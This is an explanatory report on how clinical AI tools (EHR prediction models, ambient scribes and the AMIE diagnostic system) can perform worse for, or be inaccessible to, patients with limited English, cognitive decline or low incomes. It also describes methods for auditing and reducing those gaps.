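# Bias and access gaps in clinical AI for non-English speakers, patients with cognitive decline and low-income patients

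## The tools, the three groups of patients, and where a gap can arise

Clinical AI is software used in medical care to predict illness, write up visits or talk with patients about their symptoms. A tool is biased against a group of patients when it makes more errors, or more serious ones, for them than for everyone else. An access gap exists when some patients cannot use a tool at all, even if it works well for those who can. People who speak little English, have failing memory or reasoning, or have low incomes are at risk of both, often for more than one reason.

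### Three kinds of tool

Prediction models use the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests, medicines and clinicians' notes. To build a model, developers take the records of past patients, choose a recorded outcome, such as a diagnosis code or a return to hospital within 30 days, and fit a model that estimates the probability of that outcome from earlier entries. The recorded outcome is called the label, and developers use it both to train the model and to check its predictions. A patient whose dementia no clinician recorded therefore appears in the data as not having it.

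An ambient scribe records a visit, transcribes it with a speech recognizer, and uses a second model to draft the sections of the clinician's note from the transcript. *Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2024) describes a system in which the history of the present illness draws on both what the doctor dictates and what the patient mentions in conversation, such as a knee that has hurt since a fall. The finished note goes into the EHR, so a scribe's uncorrected mistakes can become training data for later prediction models.

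A conversational diagnostic tool asks a patient about symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses or next steps. It runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to read, write and hold a conversation. Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a useful example because its developers have described several versions in detail, and the versions differ in a way that matters for bias.

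### AMIE and its training data

In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) built the first version on PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google LLM. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on material from one field.

| Material | Amount | What the model practised |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of US clinic visits | 98,919, of which 89,027 for training | Producing the next turn of a conversation |
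| Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 11,450 | Choosing the right answer |
| Experts' long answers to health questions | 64 | Writing an answer |
| Clinicians' summaries of intensive-care notes | 65 | Summarizing a note |
| Simulated dialogues | 11,686 in each round | Producing the next turn of a conversation |

Health records made up very little of this. The 65 notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records with about two million notes of 13 types, from which the team took five of each type. Recorded speech made up far more, with transcripts of in-person visits to over 1,000 clinicians in 51 specialties across ten years. *Speech recognition for medical conversations* (Chiu, Tripathi and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper, describes how the data were collected. A research organization placed a recorder in the clinic, with the patient's consent,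 and human transcribers typed out the audio.

Some routine decisions about these transcripts affect which patients are represented in them. Tu and colleagues kept only dialogues between a doctor and a patient. That rule excludes visits with an interpreter and visits in which a daughter answers for a father with dementia. In fine-tuning, the model had to produce a doctor's or patient's turn from the conversation up to that point, and the team used only turns of at least 30 characters, or about six words, as targets. Patients who answer in two or three words supply few such turns. Removing names and other identifying details also removed much of the information about patients' social circumstances and the clinics they attended, so it is hard to tell how many poor patients the collection includes.

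The simulated dialogues were meant to fill gaps in the range of diseases covered. For each of 5,230 conditions, the team retrieved web passages on who gets the condition, its symptoms and its treatment, and AMIE used them to write a patient's story. AMIE then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when to end the conversation. It also played a critic, which had the correct diagnosis and commented on the doctor's performance before the doctor started again with the same patient. After two such revisions, the dialogues in which the doctor reached an accurate diagnosis went into the next round of fine-tuning.

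As a result, the model practiced on many diseases but a much narrower range of people. The simulated patient had instructions to answer truthfully from a written story, which a person with memory loss often cannot do. Discarding the failed dialogues may also have removed some of the hardest interviews. Tu and colleagues concede that the simulated patients did not cover the full range of backgrounds, personalities and motivations.

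Later versions of AMIE dropped the medical training. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE's use in a Boston primary care clinic in 2025. That version ran on Gemini 2.5, Google's general model family at the time, "without any domain-specific fine-tuning". The developers steered it with prompts, which were written instructions for each phase of the interview from intake to wrap-up. They revised the prompts after comments from clinicians and trial conversations with AI-simulated patients. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which holds video consultations using Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers again relied on prompting.

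The 2025 version therefore has no medical training data to audit. Bias can still enter through the general text Gemini learned from, the wording of the prompts, and the simulated patients the developers chose for testing those prompts. Clinical records were still used to evaluate AMIE. Three physicians in Boston read each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis to compare with AMIE's, so the score could not account for anything missing from the chart.

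### Who belongs to the three groups

Most US figures on language come from a single survey question. The Census Bureau asks people aged five and over who speak another language at home how well they speak English, and those who answer "well", "not well" or "not at all" count as having limited English proficiency, according to the notes to the Migration Policy Institute's *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*. USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* reports that 74.2 million people spoke another language at home in 2025 and 63.1% of them spoke English "very well". That leaves about 27.4 million with limited proficiency, roughly 8.5% of the population aged five and over. Because people are rating their own everyday speech, their answers are only a rough guide to whether they can follow a conversation about chest pain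 or read a consent form. Proficiency also varies widely by language, with 85.2% of Hindi speakers saying they spoke English "very well", compared with 44.4% of Vietnamese speakers.

Cognitive decline is a loss of memory, attention, language or reasoning, ranging from mild cognitive impairment to dementia. The Alzheimer's Association estimates in *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* that 7.4 million Americans aged 65 and over have Alzheimer's dementia, based on symptoms alone. That is about 11% of the age group, rising from 5.2% at ages 65 to 74 to 35.8% from age 85. A national study put dementia of every cause at 10% of people 65 and over in 2016, which is lower than the figure for Alzheimer's alone. The two estimates come from different years, samples and methods (the Alzheimer's estimate extrapolates from a study in Chicago), so they support only a rough figure of one in ten.

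Neither figure includes mild cognitive impairment, where records are weakest. The Association cites one estimate that only 8% of older Americans with mild impairment have a diagnosis. Even among people with dementia in the billing records of Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, only about half report being told they have it. A developer who looks for patients with cognitive decline by searching charts or asking patients will miss a large share of them.

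The usual reference for income is the federal poverty line, which in 2025 was about $16,330 for a person living alone and $32,970 for a family of four. The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) counts 34.5 million people below it, or 10.2% of the population, the lowest rate since measurement began in 1959. The government's supplemental measure, which adds noncash benefits and tax credits to income and subtracts medical and work expenses, gives 13.1%. The choice of measure matters for older patients, whose official rate is 9.8%. The Institute for Research on Poverty's *Who Experiences Poverty?* attributes their higher supplemental rate partly to their health care spending. Many patients just above either line also struggle to pay for a prescription or a data plan, so the term "low-income" in a clinic usually covers more people than the poverty statistics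 do.

A 78-year-old woman with early dementia who speaks mostly Vietnamese and lives alone on $14,000 a year belongs to all three groups. The groups overlap more often than they would by chance. Whatley and Batalova (2013), in *Limited English Proficient Population of the United States*, found from 2011 data that people with limited English were less educated and more likely to live in poverty than the population as a whole. The Alzheimer's Association reports that dementia risk is higher among people with less education and among Hispanic and Black older adults, whose dementia is also more often missed in some studies. Adding up the totals for the three groups would therefore count many people more than once.

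### Four points at which a gap can arise

Suppose this woman has had chest pain since yesterday and her clinic offers a conversational diagnostic tool. Four things can go wrong, and each needs a different fix.

The data may contain too few patients like her, or wrong labels for them. They may also reflect the habits of the clinicians who produced them. Tu and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians were less patient-centered when talking with Black patients, and warn that a model could copy or amplify such patterns.

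A gap can also arise in how the tool interprets what the patient says. She may describe the pain in a Vietnamese idiom, lose the thread halfway through a question, or give yesterday's events in the wrong order. If the tool takes spoken input, speech recognition adds more errors. In the 2024 work on clinical notes, the word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words as a share of the words spoken) was 47.3% for patients and 31.4% for doctors. In 2017, Chiu and colleagues found a smaller gap with one of their models, 23.3% for patients and 17.4% for doctors, and thought the recorder had probably been closer to the doctor. Neither system represents today's best, but a better model would not correct the placement of the recorder.

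A gap can also arise in the advice. Even if the tool has every fact right, it may rate a patient's pain as less urgent because of how she phrased it, recommend a specialist she cannot afford, or give her a list of steps she will not remember.

Patients need access to a tool before any of this can happen, although developers often consider access last. A patient may have no laptop, no account on the clinic's website and nobody to help her log in. The Boston study admitted only patients whose records listed English as their primary language and who could use a device other than a cell phone. A tool makes no errors on patients who never reach it, so its accuracy figures look better than they would if those patients were included.

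A wrong diagnosis does not by itself show which of these points failed. For example, AMIE's accuracy fell in simulations with patients of low English literacy, and the cause could be its questions, its reading of the answers or its later reasoning. Swapping one part of the process at a time helps to find the cause. Tu and colleagues did this to learn why AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians. When they gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' own interviews, its accuracy hardly changed, so they concluded that it gathered information about as well as the physicians did and interpreted it better. Repeating this swap for each patient group would help show whether a system misunderstood the patients or advised them badly.

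### Measuring accuracy group by group

Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. A subgroup test measures a tool's results separately for each group of patients. Take an invented tool that screens 1,000 older patients for dementia, 100 of whom have limited English proficiency:

| | Fluent in English | Limited English | All patients |
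|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with dementia | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 162 | 12 | 174 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Patients without dementia | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Of these, cleared | 648 | 56 | 704 |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% | 88% |

Among patients with limited English, the tool misses 40% of those who are ill and wrongly flags 30% of those who are well, but a buyer who sees only the last column would think it sound. The group had only 20 ill patients, and catching 12 of them is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 39% to 78%, so a useful subgroup test has to deliberately recruit enough ill patients from each group.

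Some tools produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Researchers use a different measure for these tools, top-k accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears among the first k entries. The result depends heavily on k. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) ran an AMIE model on 302 difficult published cases. The correct diagnosis was first in 29% of its lists and among the first ten in 59%. Like the last column of the table, any such figure is an average that can hide poor performance for one group. The video version of AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of 100 acted scenarios, compared with 77% for physicians, but Nagda and colleagues still call testing with older patients who have sensory or cognitive impairments an essential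 next step.

All these measures depend on knowing who is really ill. In the earlier example of 20 patients with dementia and limited English, clinicians might have diagnosed only 12, the same 12 whom the tool flags. Measured against the patients' charts, the tool's sensitivity in this group would then rise from 60% to 100%. Its specificity would also rise, from 70% to 73%, because the eight people whom both the clinicians and the tool missed would count as healthy patients correctly cleared.

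## Checking who is in the health records and what the labels measure

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with dementia, and clinicians have recorded the diagnosis for 80 of them in the first group and 50 in the second. A model that reproduces the records perfectly finds 80% of the people with dementia in the first group and 50% in the second, but a subgroup test scored against those records shows a sensitivity of 100% in both.

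Records like these can also make a better model look worse. For example, a model might find 70 of the 100 ill people in the second group, including the 50 with a diagnosis, and flag nobody who is well. Judged against the record, 20 of its 70 flags count as false alarms, so its measured specificity is 98% instead of 100%. A developer who relied on these scores would choose the other model, which misses half of the ill people in the group.

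Evaluations of conversational diagnostic tools have the same problem when they check the tool's diagnoses against patients' charts, as AMIE's Boston study did. If a tool suggests dementia for a patient whose doctors never looked for it, the suggestion counts as an error.

### How a record comes to reflect care instead of illness

A clinic's data leave out people who never visited. NeurologyLive's *Disparities in Memory Clinic Visits and Dementia Severity Identified in Disadvantaged Neighborhoods* (2023) describes a large memory clinic where Black patients from less affluent neighborhoods were underrepresented and had more severe dementia at their first visit. A developer can check for underrepresentation by comparing the patients in the data with census figures for the area the clinic serves, by age, language and neighborhood income. The developer can also compare how advanced the illness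 was at each group's first visit. If one group's illness was more advanced, that suggests people in the group with milder illness never came.

Patients who do attend may still have sparse records. *Evaluating Sociodemographic Bias in an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Cognitive Impairment* (Magdamo, He and colleagues, 2025) tested Decipher-AI on 22,000 primary care patients aged 65 and over at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital network. The model uses clinicians' notes and coded data to find patients with undiagnosed cognitive impairment. Given one patient with a dementia-related diagnosis code and one without, it ranked the first higher 80% of the time. Its performance did not differ significantly by sex, race or ethnicity, so an audit by race alone would have missed that it performed worse for patients from disadvantaged neighborhoods. These patients had fewer visits and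 fewer notes containing words about cognition. The labels were diagnosis codes, so some of the model's apparent false alarms may have been the undiagnosed patients it was meant to find.

A developer can look for thin records by counting visits, notes and years without a visit in each group. *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses the number of notes from the preceding year to account for how many chances clinicians had to record a memory complaint. Repeating a subgroup test among patients with similar numbers of notes shows how much of a gap between groups thin records could explain, but it does not help the patients who have thin records.

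Some information is missing because nobody ordered the test. Asence (2022), in *Risk of Undiagnosed Dementia and Care-Seeking Behaviors Among Asian Americans*, studied 6,075 Asian American members of Kaiser Permanente Washington, which both insures and treats its patients. Over three years, 0.7% of those who preferred an Asian language had a cognitive test, compared with 1.7% of those who preferred English. In the same groups, 4.2% and 5.4% had a visit about memory, so attendance seems to explain only part of the difference. The first group had about one tested patient for every six with such a visit, and the second had about one for every three. Only nine patients in the first group had a test, so its ratio is rough. Still, dividing tests by relevant visits helps to separate patients who did not come from patients whom doctors did not test.

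Asence also compared the groups on eRADAR, a score that estimates the risk of undiagnosed dementia from 31 items in the record, including diagnoses, medicines and visits. Patients who preferred an Asian language had a lower average score, 0.9% against 1.1%. They may have been healthier, and fewer of them were over 80. Doctors may also have recorded fewer of their illnesses, which would lower the score too. Asence could not distinguish between these two explanations.

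In *The Relationship Between Immigrant Status and Undiagnosed Dementia*, Franco and Choi (2019) used national survey data from 2011 and found that the odds of undiagnosed dementia were twice as high for immigrants as for people born in the US. Many immigrants speak fluent English, so the finding is only indirect evidence about language, but it is a reason not to take a low score from the record as a sign of good health.

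Records can also miss diagnoses when care is split between providers. A patient who uses a free clinic, an emergency department and two hospital networks may have a diagnosis recorded in one system but not in the one whose data the developer holds. Linking records or insurance claims for a sample of patients shows how often this happens. Developers can make the problem worse by excluding people with incomplete histories. In a Mayo Clinic study of dementia prediction, *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) excluded patients with no entry in a five-year window and patients without dementia who had less than a year of follow-up. They warn that these rules may have removed people with fragmented care and made the models' bias look smaller than it was. Developers can check for this with little work by counting how many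 people each rule removes from each group.

Missed diagnoses are harder to count, because someone has to examine patients whose charts show nothing wrong. *Prevalence of Unrecognized Cognitive Impairment in Federally Qualified Health Centers* (Kulshreshtha, Parker and colleagues, 2024) reports on 204 patients aged 65 and over who had no recorded diagnosis of cognitive impairment and attended five Indianapolis clinics that mainly serve low-income people. After interviews, a neurological examination and cognitive tests, a panel of specialists concluded that 62.3% had mild impairment and 12.3% had dementia. The true shares could be lower, because the researchers approached 844 people and those worried about their memory may have been more willing to take part.

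Reviewing charts costs less than examining patients. *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* combines a search for 114 diagnosis codes with an expert review of charts from a sample of 525 patients. It also uses indirect signs such as dementia medicines and missed appointments. Reviewers can find an impairment that a clinician described but never coded, though they will miss any that nobody noticed.

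### Language, income and wording in the record

All these checks depend on knowing who belongs to each group. *Exploring health inequalities by language proficiency* (Yeoh and Stafford, 2026) examined the records of 314,754 adults in Brent, a London borough where a third of residents mainly speak a language other than English. The records of 31% showed neither a first language nor any sign of poor English. These patients were younger than the others and had half as many contacts with their family doctor as English speakers did, so a developer who counts them as English speakers changes the comparison group.

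Recorded language needs can also be out of date. Yeoh and Stafford found a recent entry showing poor English for 3.0% of adults and an entry at least four years old for another 4.1%. A further 0.5% had such an entry even though English was listed as their first language. The total, 7.5%, matches the census figure for people in Brent who speak English poorly or not at all. This doesn't show that the records identify the right people, because some people with old entries have probably learned English since, and others who need help have no entry. Among the English speakers with an entry, 6% had a learning disability, compared with 1.3% of other English speakers, so some entries may reflect a different communication need. Checking for contradictions between fields catches some of these errors, but asking a sample of patients how well they speak English and whether they want an interpreter catches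 more.

Income is usually missing, so researchers infer it from the patient's address. The Mayo Clinic team compared two ways to do this. The Area Deprivation Index ranks small neighborhoods using census data, while the HOUSES index uses four facts about the patient's own home. Of 652 people whom HOUSES placed in the lowest quarter, only 12% lived in an area that ranked among the most deprived nationally, and 40% in one that ranked low within Minnesota. The area index therefore misses poor families in comfortable neighborhoods. Developers should run subgroup tests with more than one measure and, where possible, ask some patients about their income.

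Clinicians' wording can also introduce judgments into the data. A clinician may write that a patient "refused" a scan when she did not understand why she needed it. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, reports that "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about White patients. The notes came from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database that also supplied AMIE's training summaries. Word counts are a quick way to find suspect terms, but to judge whether a description was unfair, someone has to read a sample of the notes and check whether the patient had an explanation, or an interpreter, before saying no.

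### A risk score that predicted cost

A proxy label is used in place of what one wants to know. The best-known example concerned race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

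The score used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of care in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, care in the following year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A developer who checked only whether patients with the same score had similar costs would have judged the score fair.

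Obermeyer and colleagues compared the score with illness and found that, at the cutoff for automatic entry to the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

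To isolate the effect of the label, they trained three new models on the same data and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
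| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, though any of the three choices might seem reasonable. Doctors' judgment did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

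The study did not measure income, so it has no estimate for poor patients, but the mechanism does not depend on race. Obermeyer and colleagues list poverty among the likely reasons for lower spending, even though everyone in their sample had insurance. A patient with no car, or with a job she cannot leave during clinic hours, sees doctors less often. Her costs fall even though she is just as ill, and a model that predicts cost ranks her as low-risk. Delayed care can also raise costs by ending in an expensive emergency, so developers should measure the effect in their own data. They can compare blood pressure or blood sugar control across income groups among patients with similar scores, although these results exist only for patients who had the tests.

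A dementia code is also a proxy label, because a patient gets one only after seeing a clinician who suspects dementia and, usually, having some testing.

### Predicting dementia by socioeconomic status

Liu and colleagues tested how much these problems affect dementia prediction in two cohorts from Olmsted County, Minnesota. Comparing the two cohorts helps show where errors come from. In the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging (3,041 people), a committee diagnosed participants after detailed cognitive assessments. In the Rochester Epidemiology Project (19,572 people), the label was the first dementia code in the patient's records. For each cohort, the team trained four standard types of model (logistic regression, support vector machine, random forest and naive Bayes) on five years of diagnosis codes to predict dementia in the following year.

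They scored the models by balanced error rate, the average of the share of ill people missed and the share of healthy people wrongly flagged. Random guessing gives 50%. In the smaller cohort, every model had a higher error rate for people of low socioeconomic status, whichever index the team used. With naive Bayes and the HOUSES index, the rates were 46.2% for the low group and 39.3% for everyone else. In the larger cohort, three of the four models showed the same pattern, usually with smaller gaps. For example, the random forest's error rates on the national area index were 27.7% for the low group and 25.8% for everyone else.

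Missed diagnoses cannot easily explain the gap in the smaller cohort, because the committee made its diagnoses whether or not a participant's own doctor had noticed a problem. Sparse records are not an obvious explanation either, because people with low socioeconomic status on the HOUSES index had nearly as many years with a visit as the rest. They averaged 0.17 years without a visit over the five years, compared with 0.12 for the others, a difference of less than three weeks. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to training the model mostly on better-off patients, which makes it fit them best.

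The gap is uncertain. The team found nearly every difference statistically significant, but many of the error ranges overlap widely. The HOUSES averages also combine opposite results for men and women. With the random forest, the error rate was 37.7% for men of low status and 26.9% for other men, but 27.5% for women of low status and 32.7% for other women. Both cohorts were at least 96% White, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

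Liu and colleagues then tried to close the gap by oversampling, which adds copies or imitations of underrepresented patients to the training data. They created artificial patients by blending the records of similar real ones until both status groups were the same size. The table shows the results in the smaller cohort when they balanced the groups by HOUSES. Each figure is the relative difference in error rate, so 10% means the low-status group's error rate was one-tenth higher, and a negative figure means it was lower.

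| Model | HOUSES gap before | HOUSES gap after | National area gap before | National area gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.1% | 2.2% | 8.4% | 25.1% |
| Logistic regression | 11.0% | 3.4% | 33.6% | −14.9% |
| Support vector machine | 3.6% | −0.9% | 6.9% | −2.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 17.6% | 3.8% | 34.7% | 1.2% |

The gap shrank in all four models when the team measured it with the index they had used for balancing. On the national area index, the gap tripled for the random forest and reversed for logistic regression. Only 35 people with dementia counted as low-status on that index, and about ten of them would have been in the test data, so much of the change could be due to chance. The team also didn't test whether any of the reductions were statistically significant. Balancing often made the models slightly less accurate overall, although with HOUSES three of the four improved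 for both groups.

### When a model departs from its training data

Soetan's audit of ClinicalBERT suggests that the records aren't the only source of bias, so correcting them may not be enough. ClinicalBERT's developers further trained BERT, a general language model, on notes from MIMIC-III to predict hidden words in a sentence. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, described the patient in each as a "White male", a "Black female" and so on, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to words such as "agitated" or "requested".

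Soetan then checked each difference against the notes. Of the 32 statistically significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction in the notes. For example, "requested" was nearly twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model assigned it a lower probability for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the model produced most of these associations itself and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

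The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Soetan lists only 17 of the 32 differences. By the audit's word rates, 13 of the 17 contradict the notes, but in five of the 13 the rates for the two groups are almost identical, so there is hardly any pattern to contradict. The rates for Asian patients are all multiples of one in 2,100, which suggests a sample of only about 2,100 words. Soetan also gives two sets of rates for "compliance", one higher for Black patients and the other higher for White patients.

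The associations could also have come from the large body of general text BERT was trained on before the clinical notes. Soetan compared the model only with the notes, so an association that contradicts them may still come from data. The audit covers race and gender in a single model and does not directly address language, cognition or income. It does support testing a model's output for each group even after its developers have balanced the records.

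### Which remedies are worth trying

Changing the label is the remedy with the strongest evidence. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker of the risk score, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, keeping the patients, inputs and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This remedy works only if the data contain a better measure of illness, and for dementia they often do not, because the diagnosis itself is missing.

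Developers can estimate how many cases the record misses by actively screening a random sample of patients. In the second group of the opening example, 950 patients have no recorded diagnosis, and 50 of them are ill. Suppose a team examines 200 of the 950 at random and finds ten with dementia. The team would then estimate that about 48 of the 950 are ill and that clinicians have recorded roughly half of the group's cases. With a sample of this size, the true share recorded could be anywhere from about 37% to 66%. That range is narrow enough to show that the recorded diagnoses are poor labels, but too wide to measure small differences between groups.

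Screening has to suit the patients. Kulshreshtha and colleagues enrolled only people who could consent in English, so their labels do not cover patients who cannot. Translating the consent form would solve only part of the problem. *English Proficiency, Immigration Status, and Cognitive Assessment Variability in Older Adults* (Kitchens, 2024) analyzed test results from 5,628 people on Medicare and found signs that the same tests measure cognition differently depending on how well people speak English. A low score may therefore reflect language rather than cognition and lead to a false label. *What does it take to assess dementia in community‐dwelling immigrant older adults* (Han, 2025) describes a program for Korean Americans that follows a short cognitive test with a fuller dementia rating. The second stage can correct false alarms from the first, but not cases that the short test misses.

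Reweighting takes less work, because it only makes some patients count for more during training. In the opening example, a developer could count each recorded case in the second group 1.6 times, so that its 50 cases weigh as much as the first group's 80. The other 50 ill people would still be labelled healthy. The method also assumes that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones. *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults* (2026) links undiagnosed dementia in both the United States and Brazil to younger age and an absence of memory complaints. Giving extra weight to diagnosed patients would therefore teach the model more about people who do complain of memory problems.

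Oversampling has the same limitation, since it adds records modeled on patients whose labels may already be wrong. It makes most sense when a group is small but its labels are sound, as in the Mayo cohort, where the committee diagnosed the patients. Developers who use it should check the result only on real patients, using a measure of income or socioeconomic status that they did not use for balancing.

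Collecting data from more clinics helps when whole groups are absent, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. If clinics kept the same recording habits, doubling the number of patients would give 160 and 100 recorded cases out of 200. Some of the most useful additions are small, such as asking patients about their language and whether they need an interpreter. Yeoh and Stafford recommend better language support from the moment patients register, which would also show who needs it. If clinics ask these questions at registration and repeat them every few years, later audits can use the answers.

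### What de-identification removes

Hospitals usually remove identifying details before they share records with developers, but an audit needs some of those details. The safe-harbor method in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires them to delete street addresses and most of the ZIP code, reduce dates to the year, and put everyone aged 90 or over into a single category. Without an address, a developer cannot calculate HOUSES. The study of subjective cognitive decline needed nine-digit ZIP codes to look up the Area Deprivation Index. With only the year of each visit, a developer may not be able to see a six-month gap in care. The single category for the oldest patients covers the ages at which dementia is most common.

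Language is not on HIPAA's list of identifiers, so hospitals can keep the language field when they de-identify records. But software that strips names and places from notes may also delete a mention of a patient's home country or of the daughter who interpreted. Hospitals can use the address to work out a neighborhood's deprivation rank before they delete it. The London database that Yeoh and Stafford used was de-identified but still contained first language, month of birth and the deprivation rank of the patient's neighborhood.

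Keeping these fields can make patients identifiable. A neighborhood may have only one speaker of a rare language born in a given month, and anyone who knows her could pick out her record. To avoid sharing that combination of details, a hospital can run the subgroup tests on its own secure system before removing any fields, then give the developer only the totals, with very small groups merged.

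## Checking how speech becomes text

Many EHR entries now begin as speech. An ambient scribe can lose what a patient said at any step between the recording and the clinician's review, and the finished note rarely shows where this happened.

### From the recording to the note

Suppose the 78-year-old woman from the earlier example, who has early dementia and speaks mostly Vietnamese, sees a doctor about swollen ankles. Her daughter is in the room and an interpreter is on the line. The AI scribe records through an app on the doctor's phone. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup at Stanford. The phone may miss soft speech from across the room or the interpreter's voice from a poor loudspeaker.

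Noise can also affect some speakers more than others. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) added background noise to recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. With moderate noise, the error rate of one recent recognizer, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but stayed at around 4% for Canadian ones. Testing only in quiet conditions would have shown a much smaller gap between the two accents.

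Next, software splits the recording into turns and assigns each to a voice (speaker diarization). *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) compared eight systems and found more errors in clinical conversations than in general ones. Most of the extra errors were false alarms, in which the software marked speech where there was none, and the study links them to short, rapid turns. When a relative is present, assigning a turn to the wrong person can change the medical history. If the daughter says "I hardly sleep any more", the note may list insomnia as her mother's symptom. If the daughter answers every question and the scribe attributes the answers to the patient, the note omits a sign that the patient could not answer for herself.

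The speech recognizer matches sounds to words, relying partly on which words usually follow one another. An unfamiliar accent, a slurred consonant or a switch into Vietnamese makes the match less certain. The recognizer may drop the word, substitute a more common one or write an English phrase that nobody said.

The LLM that drafts the note from the transcript may leave out a symptom or merge two conflicting accounts from a patient with memory loss into a single consistent one.

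The clinician's review is supposed to catch these errors, but a doctor who speaks no Vietnamese can check only the English half of the conversation. The review is also short. At Stanford, physicians who used the scribe spent a median of 152 seconds per visit on documentation during their shift, compared with 215 seconds without it. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept what software has produced, though nobody has yet measured how strongly it affects the review of scribes' notes.

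### Word error rate and clinical consequences

The standard score for a speech recognizer is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

To calculate the rate, someone has to type an accurate transcript to compare with the software's. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds words that nobody said, because those words count as errors but not as words spoken.

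Word error rate counts a harmless omission the same as a harmful one. If a patient says "I do not take the water pill" and the recognizer drops either "the" or "not", the error rate is 1 in 7, or 14%. Losing "the" does no harm, but if "not" is lost, the note will wrongly show that she takes the pill. Her doctor may then raise the dose for her swollen ankles instead of asking why she stopped.

In *WER is Unaware* (2025), Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues asked two clinicians whether each of 298 faulty transcriptions of patients' speech would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The speech came from 21 calls by an automated phone agent to patients after cataract surgery and from 21 mock primary care visits. Most errors made no difference, and the word error rate poorly predicted which ones did. These judgments are partly subjective, though. The clinicians initially agreed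 on 79% of the cases, and most of their disagreements were over whether an error had minimal impact or none.

A speech recognizer with a lower error rate can be more dangerous. Suppose that in 1,000 words one recognizer makes 80 errors, two of which change the clinical meaning, while another makes 50 errors, six of which do. The second has a lower word error rate, 5% against 8%, but three times as many serious errors. A buyer should ask for the number of total errors and serious errors in each patient group. A single weighted score would require deciding how many missing uses of "the" are as serious as one missing "not", so reporting serious errors separately is simpler.

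Some developers count errors in medical words alone. *MedWER* (2026) tested speech recognizers on accented English full of drug names and found that general-purpose systems' error rates were 7.8 to 10.3 percentage points higher for medical words than for all words. MedASR, a recognizer specialized for medical dictation, had the lowest error rate on medical words, at 18.6% compared with 30.6% for the best general-purpose system. But its overall error rate in mock consultations was 42.8%, so a good score on medical words did not mean it could transcribe a conversation accurately. A score limited to medical words would also miss a dropped "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

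### Accents and dialects

The best-known study of racial gaps in speech recognition, now mostly of historical interest, tested five commercial recognizers on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers (Koenecke et al., 2020). *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) gives the average error rates as 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. It also describes a 2024 study by Zolnoori and colleagues of home health visits, which included only 35 patients. The best of the four recognizers in that study had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients.

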